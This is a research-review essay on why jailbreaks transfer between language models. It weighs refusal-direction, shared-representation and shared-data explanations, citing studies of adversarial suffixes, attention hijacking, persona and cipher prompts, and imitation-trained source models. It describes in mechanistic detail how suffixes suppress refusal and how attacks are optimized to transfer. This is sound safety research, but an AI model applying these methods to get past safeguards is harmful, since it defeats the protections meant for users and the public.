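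Arditi and colleagues also note that their result seems to conflict with earlier work, which found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The findings could both be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found. A suffix could then lower the refusal signal while hardly changing the representation of harmfulness.

The researchers acknowledge that this part of the paper covers only one model and one suffix. They wanted to study more, but had trouble finding suffixes that worked across requests and also transferred across models. So the best-known analysis of how a suffix attack works inside a model concerns a suffix that nobody had shown to transfer to another model.

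### The attention shift across many suffixes

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the attention shift on a much larger scale. They optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for one request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. They also ran smaller checks on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

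In their first experiment, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the chat-template tokens after the request from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the paths from the suffix to other tokens only occasionally had this effect. The suffix seems to do more than make the model open its reply by agreeing, because when the researchers supplied an agreeing opening themselves, blocking the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail for most suffixes.

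They also did the reverse. They took 300 pairs of prompts in which the same request failed with one suffix and succeeded with another, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. This made most of the failed jailbreaks succeed. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction at these same tokens.

To measure how much a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated what they call its dominance. If **y** is the total attention output at the last template token and **y**ₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, then

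$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{y}_s, \mathbf{y} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2},$$

and the dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25.

Optimized suffixes had at least 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including harmless instructions, random words and a readable jailbreak. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have more dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layers in Gemma 2 and 0.62 in Qwen2.5. Dominance therefore explains a fair amount, but far from all, of the variation in how many requests a suffix works on. The trend also held among prompts the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

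They also weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens. On prompts chosen to have a 60% success rate, the rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points at most.

This extends the attention result from one suffix to well over a thousand, and from one model to three families, which supports the idea that suffixes disrupt different models in a similar way. But Ben-Tov and colleagues tested each suffix on the model used to make it, so they measured universality rather than transfer. They also leave open how the attention shift relates to the refusal direction. A suffix that draws attention away from the request at these tokens might weaken anything the model computes from the request there, including refusal. In that case the weakness would lie in attention generally, and models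 could share it even if their refusal mechanisms had little in common.

### Measuring how a suffix moves a request

Ball and colleagues tested whether the size of the drop along the refusal direction predicts which suffixes transfer, which neither of these studies did. They used Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in total, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix. A language model judged the replies and agreed with a human checker on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

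They described each pair with three quantities. Let **r** be the refusal direction, **a** the model's activation on the request alone, and **a**′ its activation on the request with the suffix.

Refusal connectivity is how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction:

$$s = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{r} \rangle.$$

Suffix push is how much the suffix lowers that value:

$$\Delta = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{r} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{r} \rangle.$$

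Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all the directions perpendicular to **r**. If **p**(**a**) is the part of **a** that lies along **r**, then

$$\delta = \lVert (\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}')) - (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a})) \rVert.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a suffix moves a request's activation from (5, 1) to (1, 3). The refusal connectivity is 5, the first coordinate before the suffix is added. The push is 4, because the first coordinate falls from 5 to 1. The orthogonal shift is 2, because the second coordinate rises from 1 to 3.

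If suffixes work only by lowering the refusal signal, push should predict success and orthogonal shift should matter little. Requests that start further along the refusal direction should also be harder to jailbreak, because the same push leaves more of the signal. For example, a push of 4 would reduce a signal of 5 to 1, but a signal of 8 only to 4.

### Which suffixes work on new requests

Ball and colleagues first found that, in all four models, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, while the three least successful hardly changed it. This extends Arditi and colleagues' observation from one suffix in Qwen 1.8B to several suffixes in four other models.

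They then put all three quantities in one logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). The regression also accounted for unmeasured reasons why some requests and suffixes succeed more often than others. A coefficient of β means that raising a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β when the other quantities are at their averages.

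| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Odds ratio for push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the measured quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The results mostly fit the account. A larger push raised the odds that a jailbreak succeeded in every model, by a factor of 2.9 in Llama 3.2 and 21 to 37 in the others. Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak in three of the four models, and in Vicuna connectivity had a larger effect than push. Orthogonal shift had smaller effects, raising the odds in two models and lowering them in the other two.

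A large odds ratio doesn't necessarily mean success is likely. For a typical request and suffix, the fitted model gives Llama 2 a success probability of about 0.06%. Raising push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 37 but only brings the probability to about 2%. In Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase raises the probability from about 3% to 39%.

The account also fits Llama 3.2 much less well than the other models. The measured quantities explain only 19% of the variance in Llama 3.2, while adding the unmeasured differences between requests and between suffixes brings the total to 66%. Much of the variance in this model is therefore tied to properties of the requests and suffixes that distance along and away from the refusal direction doesn't capture.

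Other research suggests that suffixes do more than lower activations along the refusal direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured how far a prompt's activations are from those of ordinary prompts. Plain harmful and plain harmless requests both had a median distance of 2.7, while requests with optimized suffixes had a median of 7.1. So although a suffixed request can look harmless along the refusal direction, its activations as a whole are unlike those of ordinary requests, harmful or harmless.

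Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes transfer better between requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity with both the model's own activations and a separate program that compares sentences. Similarity helped, but not much. Its coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, the largest corresponding to an odds ratio of 1.9, and it explained less than 5% of the variance in every model. This is consistent with a suffix acting on a signal that many kinds of harmful requests share, rather than on the topic of the request used to make it. It is also consistent with the suffix crowding out whatever request comes before it.

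### Does lowering the signal cause success?

Push may not explain why suffixes succeed. This study takes the refusal direction from the final token before the reply, where, on Zhao and colleagues' evidence, it tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Any suffix that prevents refusal, however it does so, might therefore lower this signal. Push and success could then be strongly correlated even if suffixes worked in several unrelated ways.

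The ablation and addition experiments show that changing the signal changes what the model does, so the signal is more than a readout of a decision made elsewhere. But many different causes could lower it. A suffix might do so by drawing attention away from the request, and a role-play by making the request seem legitimate. If we found that both lower the signal, we would learn about the last step before the reply but little about why either prompt works.

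Ball and colleagues ran two small tests of causation. In the first, they had Vicuna reword each request ten times and checked whether the versions further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak. They were slightly harder. The correlation between position along the direction and jailbreak success was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, so position accounted for about 0.6% and 3% of the variation in success. Rewording a request also changes other things about it, which makes even this small effect hard to attribute to the direction alone.

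The second test changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. With the best of six settings, the share of successful pairs rose from 1.38% to 2.14% (from 552 to 855 out of 40,000). A similar change that favoured a larger orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. Choosing the best of six settings tends to exaggerate the gain, and some of the settings did worse than the original search. Both experiments used only 20 requests.

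These results suggest that aiming for either a larger push or a larger shift in the perpendicular directions helps somewhat. The simplest version of the account wouldn't predict the second effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) also reports that suffixes made to imitate the removal of refusal stopped models from using refusal phrases but only partly succeeded under a stricter judge.

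### Transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

All of the results above come from testing suffixes on the model used to make them. The account explains transfer between models only if the same suffix lowers the refusal signal in both. This doesn't follow from each model having such a signal, because the processes that trigger the signal in each model may not have a similar weakness.

Ball and colleagues tested this with one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. They used 9,900 request-suffix pairs in each direction, a hundredth of the number they used within each model.

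For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, push predicted success with a coefficient of 1.34, or an odds ratio of 3.8. Refusal connectivity made success less likely (−1.26), and orthogonal shift made it somewhat more likely (0.53). Together, the three quantities explained 35% of the variance. Push had an effect in the direction the account predicts, though a weaker one than among Qwen's own suffixes.

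For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, none of the quantities had a significant effect, and the estimate for push was negative. Very few of these suffixes worked, and the fitted baseline implies odds of success of about one in 12 billion for a typical pair, which suggests there were too few successes to give sensible estimates. The result is therefore not evidence against the account, but the positive evidence comes only from transfer in one direction between one pair of small models.

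If the suffixes suppress the same refusal mechanism in both models, that could explain why they transfer better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough to lower its refusal signal might easily lower Qwen's, while a suffix only just strong enough for Qwen would fail on Llama 3.2. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes. If many different strings can jailbreak a model, some strings made for another model will work on it too, whether or not the two models refuse in the same way.

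Even the positive result is difficult to interpret because Ball and colleagues don't specify which model's activations they used to calculate push. If they used Qwen's, the result shows that suffixes from Llama 3.2 lower Qwen's refusal signal when they succeed, just as Qwen's own suffixes do, but not that they worked the same way in Llama 3.2. If they used Llama 3.2's, the result would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, because a suffix's effect inside one model would predict its success on another. The coefficient for refusal connectivity is almost the same as for Qwen's own suffixes (−1.26 and −1.29), which perhaps makes it more likely that they used Qwen's activations.

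A more direct test would measure how much the same suffixes reduce the refusal signal in both Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The account would have the support it currently lacks if the suffixes that reduce the signal most in one model also reduced it most in the other, and if this held for many pairs of models. Even then, the signal might play the same role in both models but be computed differently in each. Moving a refusal direction from one model into another is a better test of whether they also share its geometry.

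## The case that models share general representations, and jailbreaks exploit them

A jailbreak could also transfer because two models share something other than their safety training. In June 2025, Angell and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text in general. If two models represent text similarly, they probably have similar flaws, and a prompt that exploits a flaw in one should often work on the other. The final version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), concludes that transfer follows from this similarity and is not a fragile by-product of safety training.

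The researchers measured similarity only on harmless prompts, which give a model nothing to refuse, to separate their idea from a shared refusal mechanism. This similarity predicted transfer, though loosely. If transfer depended only on how models refuse, there would be no obvious reason to expect this.

### What the flaw might be

The 2025 paper doesn't identify the flaw, but in a talk about the work, Angell (2026) pointed to superposition as a possible source. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activity in one feature also registers slightly along the directions of others.

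In a hypothetical example, ten features unrelated to harm each have a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the refusal direction. A suffix that activates each feature with a strength of 5 lowers the refusal signal by 10 × 5 × 0.1 = 5. If a second model has a similar arrangement of features, the same suffix lowers its refusal signal too.

In this version of the idea, a jailbreak still works by lowering the refusal signal, which is compatible with what Arditi and colleagues and Ball and colleagues found. The disagreement is about whether transfer requires two models to share the machinery that safety training produces or the arrangement of ordinary features around it. Angell thought this kind of interference fitted optimized suffixes better than persona prompts (which ask the model to play a character or present the request as legitimate), and he suspected that different jailbreaks work in different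 ways.

### Measuring jailbreak strength and transfer

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model, or about two million replies. A language model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

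They define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average score of the ten replies, and its success as the highest score:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \delta = \max_j s_j,$$

where *s*ⱼ is the score of reply *j*. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1, so a single reply would have been a poor guide.

To measure transfer, the researchers tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target, counting a highest score of at least 0.5 as a success. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source model predicts success on the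 target no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source model than every failed one.

The AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it transfers, not how often jailbreaks transfer. If 3,000 prompts work on the source model and only the strongest 100 of them work on the target, the AUROC is 1, although only about 3% of the jailbreaks transferred. If nearly every prompt works on both models, the transfer rate is close to 100%, but the AUROC can be close to 0.5 if the few failures are unrelated to strength on the source model.

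Two models can also get a high AUROC without sharing a weakness to jailbreaks. Some of the 313 requests are probably milder than others, and a model might answer those with or without a jailbreak. If both models answer the same mild requests, strength on one will predict success on the other. Meade and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the success rate of the plain requests, but the AUROC doesn't include this correction.

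### Measuring similarity on harmless prompts

Activations from two models are hard to compare directly because the vectors often have different numbers of dimensions. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts have similar activations within each model. They took the first 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and recorded each model's activation at the last chat-template token before the reply, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the nearest activations.

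Drawing an arrow from every prompt to each of its 100 neighbours gives a graph for each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the number of arrows that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in either:

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, for example, scored 0.28. This means that their two lists of 100 neighbours for each prompt had about 44 in common on average, out of about 156 different neighbours across both lists (44/156 ≈ 0.28). Two random lists would share about one. Scores above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours, were rare.

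Other papers often define the score differently. For example, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses the plain share of neighbours in common, which would give these two models a score of 0.44 instead of 0.28.

Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change which ones are closest to each other, so it doesn't change the score. If the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' mathematical model differ only by a rotation, their score is a perfect 1, even though a change copied directly from one to the other usually fails. The score is therefore better than a direct comparison of vectors for finding a common arrangement.

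However, the score may partly measure how similarly the models behave, as well as how they represent the meaning of text. It uses activations at the last token before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, and these activations probably reflect what the model is about to write. Two models might group the same prompts together because they are about to write similar replies, such as a list or a short poem.

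### What the study found

The researchers plotted AUROC against similarity for 380 pairs of models, counting A to B and B to A as separate pairs. But similarity is the same in both directions, and they averaged the AUROC over both, so there are only 190 different results.

No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had high AUROCs. In this sample, similarity therefore looks sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The 2025 paper describes the overall correlation as positive but gives no coefficient, and Angell said in his talk that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

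Gupta and colleagues proved that a change to the input can transfer between networks with different representations, so it is no surprise that similarity isn't necessary for transfer. The claim that similarity is sufficient is more interesting, but the study could test it only on the highly similar pairs that happened to be among these 20 models.

The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a sign that it strengthens as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 different pairs. Three of the six are 70B versions of Llama 3 and two are Qwen2.5 models, so four of the pairs come from within a family. If those four pairs have both high similarity and high AUROC, they could account for much of the trend.

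The choice of layer may also make the relation look stronger than it is. The researchers used activations from four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, and choosing a measurement this way tends to exaggerate the correlation. The problem would be minor if other depths gave similar results.

### Model families and safety training

The main alternative explanation is that similar models usually come from the same developer. Based on the paper's list of models, 57 of the 190 pairs are within the same family. Angell said that pairs from different families were less similar, which he would expect because models in the same family may learn from the same data or from each other's outputs.

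Models in the same family probably also share safety training. If a company trains several models on the same examples of refusals, they will tend to refuse the same requests in the same way, so a jailbreak that works on one may work on the others. Similarity on harmless prompts would then predict transfer only because similar models tend to have the same developer.

Model family alone could create the whole correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that every pair within a family has a similarity of about 0.5 and an AUROC of about 0.9, while every pair from different families has about 0.25 and 0.75. The full plot would slope upward even if similarity made no difference within either group. The most useful check would be to test whether, among cross-family pairs alone, the more similar ones still show more transfer.

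The final version raises the possibility that transfer is an artifact of model families. Angell coloured same-family and cross-family pairs differently on the plot in his talk, but he gave no separate correlation for either group. He also acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else. The researchers' main answer is an experiment that trained models to imitate the harmless replies of models from other families. This increased both similarity and transfer.

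An audience member at the talk raised the related objection that versions of Llama from just before and just after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but the later one would refuse harmful requests that the earlier one would answer. Angell replied that a correlation based only on harmless prompts is stronger evidence, because such prompts are a weaker test of similarity. He accepted that someone could construct a counterexample, and said this was why the study used so much data.

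More data doesn't fully resolve the objection, because all 20 models had already received safety training. The study has no pair of models with nearly identical general representations but very different safety training. Jailbreaks should still transfer well between two such models if general representations matter more, but often shouldn't if the refusal mechanism does.

Meade and colleagues trained a model to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat, starting from the same base model. Because of that shared base, the two models probably represent harmless text similarly. Yet the imitation was much easier to jailbreak with suffixes, so many jailbreaks for it must fail on the original. This suggests that safety training matters a lot even when the rest of the model is much the same. It isn't a decisive counterexample to the claim that jailbreaks transfer between models with similar representations, because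 nobody measured how similar these two were.

*One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat. It trained a classifier to predict, from the original model's activations, which jailbreaks would transfer to the fine-tuned models. Using activations from roughly the 15th layer onward, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more on a fine-tuned model left out of its training. So the original model's representations contain information about which jailbreaks will work on models fine-tuned from it.

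But Llama 2 7B Chat already refuses harmful requests, and its descendants may have inherited its refusal mechanism along with its general representations. The paper's explanation is that transferable jailbreaks move activations out of the regions that matter for safety. This explanation fits a shared refusal mechanism at least as well as it fits a flaw in how the models represent text in general.

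### Why personas transfer better than ciphers

Angell and colleagues report that persona jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than cipher jailbreaks. They suggest this is because persona prompts use natural language, which all the models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

A simpler explanation is that some models can't read the ciphers. Eight of the 20 models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and about two-thirds of the pairs include at least one of them. If a small model can't decode a prompt, the jailbreak will fail on it, however similar its representations are to the source model's. A persona prompt doesn't have this problem because every chat model can read ordinary English to some extent.

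Angell gave an example of this kind of failure in his talk. When he removed the vowels from a request for help controlling someone else's computer, the model understood only part of it and explained an ordinary tool for logging in to remote machines. The model didn't refuse, but its reply wasn't harmful either. Mistral 7B failed in a similar way when it couldn't read Zhang and colleagues' bold letters.

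To separate the explanations, researchers could send harmless requests through each cipher and keep only the models that answer correctly. If ciphers then transferred about as well as persona prompts, the difference would have come from the models' ability to decode the ciphers. If they still transferred poorly, Angell and colleagues' explanation would be more plausible, although safety training that covers some ciphers but not others could produce the same result.

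Even successful persona prompts don't necessarily transfer widely. Angell recalled that one well-known persona prompt worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen2.5 7B, where its average score was almost 0.9, and, as far as he remembered, all three Gemma 2 models. If so, it worked that well on at most two others, and must have been much weaker on at least three of the other five Qwen2.5 models. The prompt therefore transferred between families better than it did within one, the opposite of what you'd expect if similar models shared jailbreaks. One prompt can't overturn a trend across 10,329 prompts, but it shows that overall similarity can be a poor guide to whether a particular jailbreak will transfer.

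### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Angell and colleagues connect their results to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical picture of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that this should happen even when models differ in architecture, training data or type of input, so a model trained on images and one trained on text would come to organize the same things in similar ways. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect jailbreaks to transfer between different companies' models, because those models would have similar representations and similar flaws.

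The original evidence for the hypothesis was fairly narrow. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues compared image and language models on only 1,024 images with matching texts, using ten nearest neighbours for each. Better language models shared more of these neighbours with image models, but the trend weakened with larger sets.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores even if its representations haven't become more like another model's. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the inputs so that they no longer match between the two models and measures the score that arises by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. The models still placed the same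 inputs near each other, but not at similar distances.

This criticism does little to weaken Angell and colleagues' measurements. They used a neighbour score, a kind of measure that held up after the correction, and they compared language models with each other, not with image models. The agreement they found, on 44 neighbours in 100, is also too high to be explained by chance, which would produce agreement on about one.

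A high score doesn't guarantee that a direction found in one model will have the same effect in the other, because the same prompts can be neighbours in both models while the distances between them differ. The superposition explanation depends on how strongly particular features overlap with the refusal direction, so shared neighbours alone are not enough to support it.

The correlation between similarity and transfer can hold even if the Platonic hypothesis is false, because some pairs of models can be more alike than others without all models converging. But the hypothesis predicts that as models improve, jailbreaks should transfer more easily between them, other things being equal. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show this. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks caused a large average rise in unsafe replies from smaller models but almost none from larger ones. Developers may have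 strengthened safety training faster than representations converged. If so, the hypothesis could still be true, but safety training would strongly influence which jailbreaks transfer.

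## The case that shared training data and similar behaviour are enough

Jailbreaks may transfer between models that have nothing in common internally. Two models that learned from similar data tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and so make similar mistakes. If both answer harmful requests when the prompt has a certain form, a jailbreak in that form will work on both, however differently they compute their answers.

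This explanation assumes less than those based on a shared refusal mechanism or shared representations. Gupta and colleagues prove that identical behaviour is enough for jailbreaks to transfer in an idealized case. For real models, it is unclear how far similar behaviour on ordinary prompts extends to the strange prompts used as jailbreaks.

### Two networks with the same outputs

The two networks in the proof represent an input differently, as φ(*x*) and *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), but their readouts, *w* and *Q*ᵀ*w*, compensate for the difference, so both compute the same function *f*(*x*). Any jailbreak therefore has the same effect on both. However, adding the same vector δ directly to both networks' activations is guaranteed to have the same effect only if their readouts are equal (*Q*ᵀ*w* = *w*).

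In a two-dimensional example, each network refuses when its output is positive and answers when it is negative. The first network's readout is (2, 0). A harmful request has the representation (3, 1), so the output is 6 and the network refuses. A jailbreak changes the representation to (−1, 2), so the output is −2 and the network answers. If *Q* is a quarter turn, the second network represents the two prompts as (1, −3) and (2, 1) and has the readout (0, −2). Its outputs are also 6 and −2, so the jailbreak transfers. An attacker could instead add (−4, 0) to the first network's representation of the original request, which also gives an output of −2. Adding the same vector in the second network gives (−3, −3) and leaves the output at 6, so that network still refuses.

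Gupta and colleagues also derive how little of an activation attack survives a random rotation. The most effective attack of a given length lies along *w*, and the fraction of its effect that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. Under a random rotation, *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. Its expected size in *H* = 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B, is

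$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 4096}} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1.2% of the original effect. The paper's bound puts the chance of keeping even 10% below three in a billion.

If two networks gave the same output for every input, a text attack that worked on one would work on the other, even if their designs were completely different and no mapping could align their representations. Transfer of text attacks therefore can't by itself establish that two networks' representations share a geometry.

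### From identical outputs to similar ones

Real models don't compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models' representations may differ by more than a rotation. To extend their model to networks whose outputs are only similar, suppose the first network outputs *f*(*x*) and the second outputs *f*(*x*) + *e*(*x*). A jailbreak that lowers the first network's output to −*m* also works on the second if *e* is less than *m* for that prompt.

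Under the extended model, transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is and how similarly the networks behave. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength and the similarity of two models' activations both predicted transfer. The extended model predicts much the same result without referring to activations.

It also fits the suggestion by Zou and colleagues that a long search can overfit, since a suffix tuned to peculiarities of the source model would lower that model's output without lowering the target's.

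However, *e* has to be small for the jailbreak itself. Two models can agree on almost everything users normally send but still differ on a string of gibberish, as Llama 2 7B Chat and the imitation trained by Meade and colleagues did. If "similar behaviour" includes behaviour on jailbreaks, the explanation is circular, because transfer is similar behaviour on jailbreaks. The explanation needs a reason why learning from similar data would make models agree on inputs unlike anything in that data.

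### Fragile features in image classifiers

Earlier research on image classifiers offers one possible reason. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. An image that fools one classifier often fools others with different designs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this happens because the changes exploit real patterns in the training data that people can't see.

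They define a feature as a function *g* that assigns a number to each image. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

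Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps it predict the label, so the classifier learns fragile features as well as robust ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image so that a standard classifier mistook it for another class, chosen by a fixed rule, and then labelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. New classifiers trained on it still got 43.7% of ordinary test images right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for classifiers trained on the original data. A classifier that relied on the visible features would have mislabelled ordinary images, so the new classifiers must have learned fragile features that also occur in those images.

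To connect this to transfer, the researchers made a mislabelled dataset using one classifier, a ResNet-50, and trained networks of five different designs on it. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that learned more from this dataset. Five designs are a small sample, but this is the pattern to expect if transfer comes from different networks learning the same fragile features.

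Some adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of one network instead of patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that they couldn't be used to train a good classifier. If jailbreaks also vary in this way, that could help explain why some transfer widely and others hardly at all.

A fragile feature in a language model's training data might be something that usually accompanies refusal but isn't the reason for it. For example, if nearly all the refused requests in several companies' data were short and direct, their models might all learn to rely partly on length and directness. A long, indirect prompt could then get past all of them.

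This example is hypothetical, and the comparison with images has limits. The image experiments allowed only changes too small to see, whereas a suffix or a role-play is visible. Ilyas and colleagues could also rebuild the training data and see how this changed what classifiers learned. Equivalent evidence for jailbreaks would come from changing the patterns in refusal data and checking whether transfer changed with them.

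### Do language models make the same mistakes?

If similar training data leads to similar errors, language models from different developers should also make the same mistakes on ordinary tasks, and to some extent they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. On a second benchmark collection, HELM, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than its random baseline. Models with the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes agreed more.

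More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Shared data could explain this, but another possible explanation is that the questions good models still get wrong tend to have one especially plausible wrong answer.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, though, the answer key may be mistaken, so some of this agreement may not be shared error.

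The high error correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are weak evidence that language models share mistakes. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architectures as causes. But it defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which creates a correlation by itself. If two forecasters guessed independently of each other and of the outcomes, with guesses that averaged 50% and had a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the outcomes were yes, the variance would be 0.25 for the outcome and 0.04 for each guess. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

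*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found much less in common. Ali tested whether 24 models tended to get particular groups of questions right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would predict. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. After Ali corrected for letter preferences, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali links to the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

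These findings can both be right, because Ali studied which questions models get wrong, while the earlier papers studied which wrong answers they choose. Together they support the idea that closely related models make similar mistakes. They are weaker evidence that any two models trained on web text do. None of the papers measured mistakes about when to refuse.

### Source models that imitate the target

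Source models trained on a target's outputs provide more direct evidence. Zou and colleagues based their suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT on research with image classifiers, where adversarial examples transfer better between a model and its imitations than between independent models. They wrote that the "ultimate test" would be to make similar imitations of Claude, GPT-4 and other models and see whether transfer improved.

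In one reported result, suffixes made on LLaMA models that had been fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better on average than suffixes from the other source models compared. If imitation works by making the source model resemble its particular target, the advantage should be greatest on Claude, but the result is an average over several commercial models and doesn't show whether it was. Imitating Claude may instead have made the source models harder to jailbreak, so that the search had to find stronger suffixes, which then worked better on all the targets.

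*LoFT* (Shah, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared how well attacks transferred before and after fine-tuning Vicuna-based source models on replies from the target commercial model. Fine-tuning raised attack success rates by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. On ChatGPT, human raters judged up to 43.6% of the replies truly harmful, about ten times the rate without fine-tuning.

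The gains look very different if success means only that the model didn't refuse. By that measure, GPT-4's success rate rose by 52.8 points to 89.7%. Most of the additional replies evidently didn't provide the harmful content, so they are poor evidence of a successful jailbreak.

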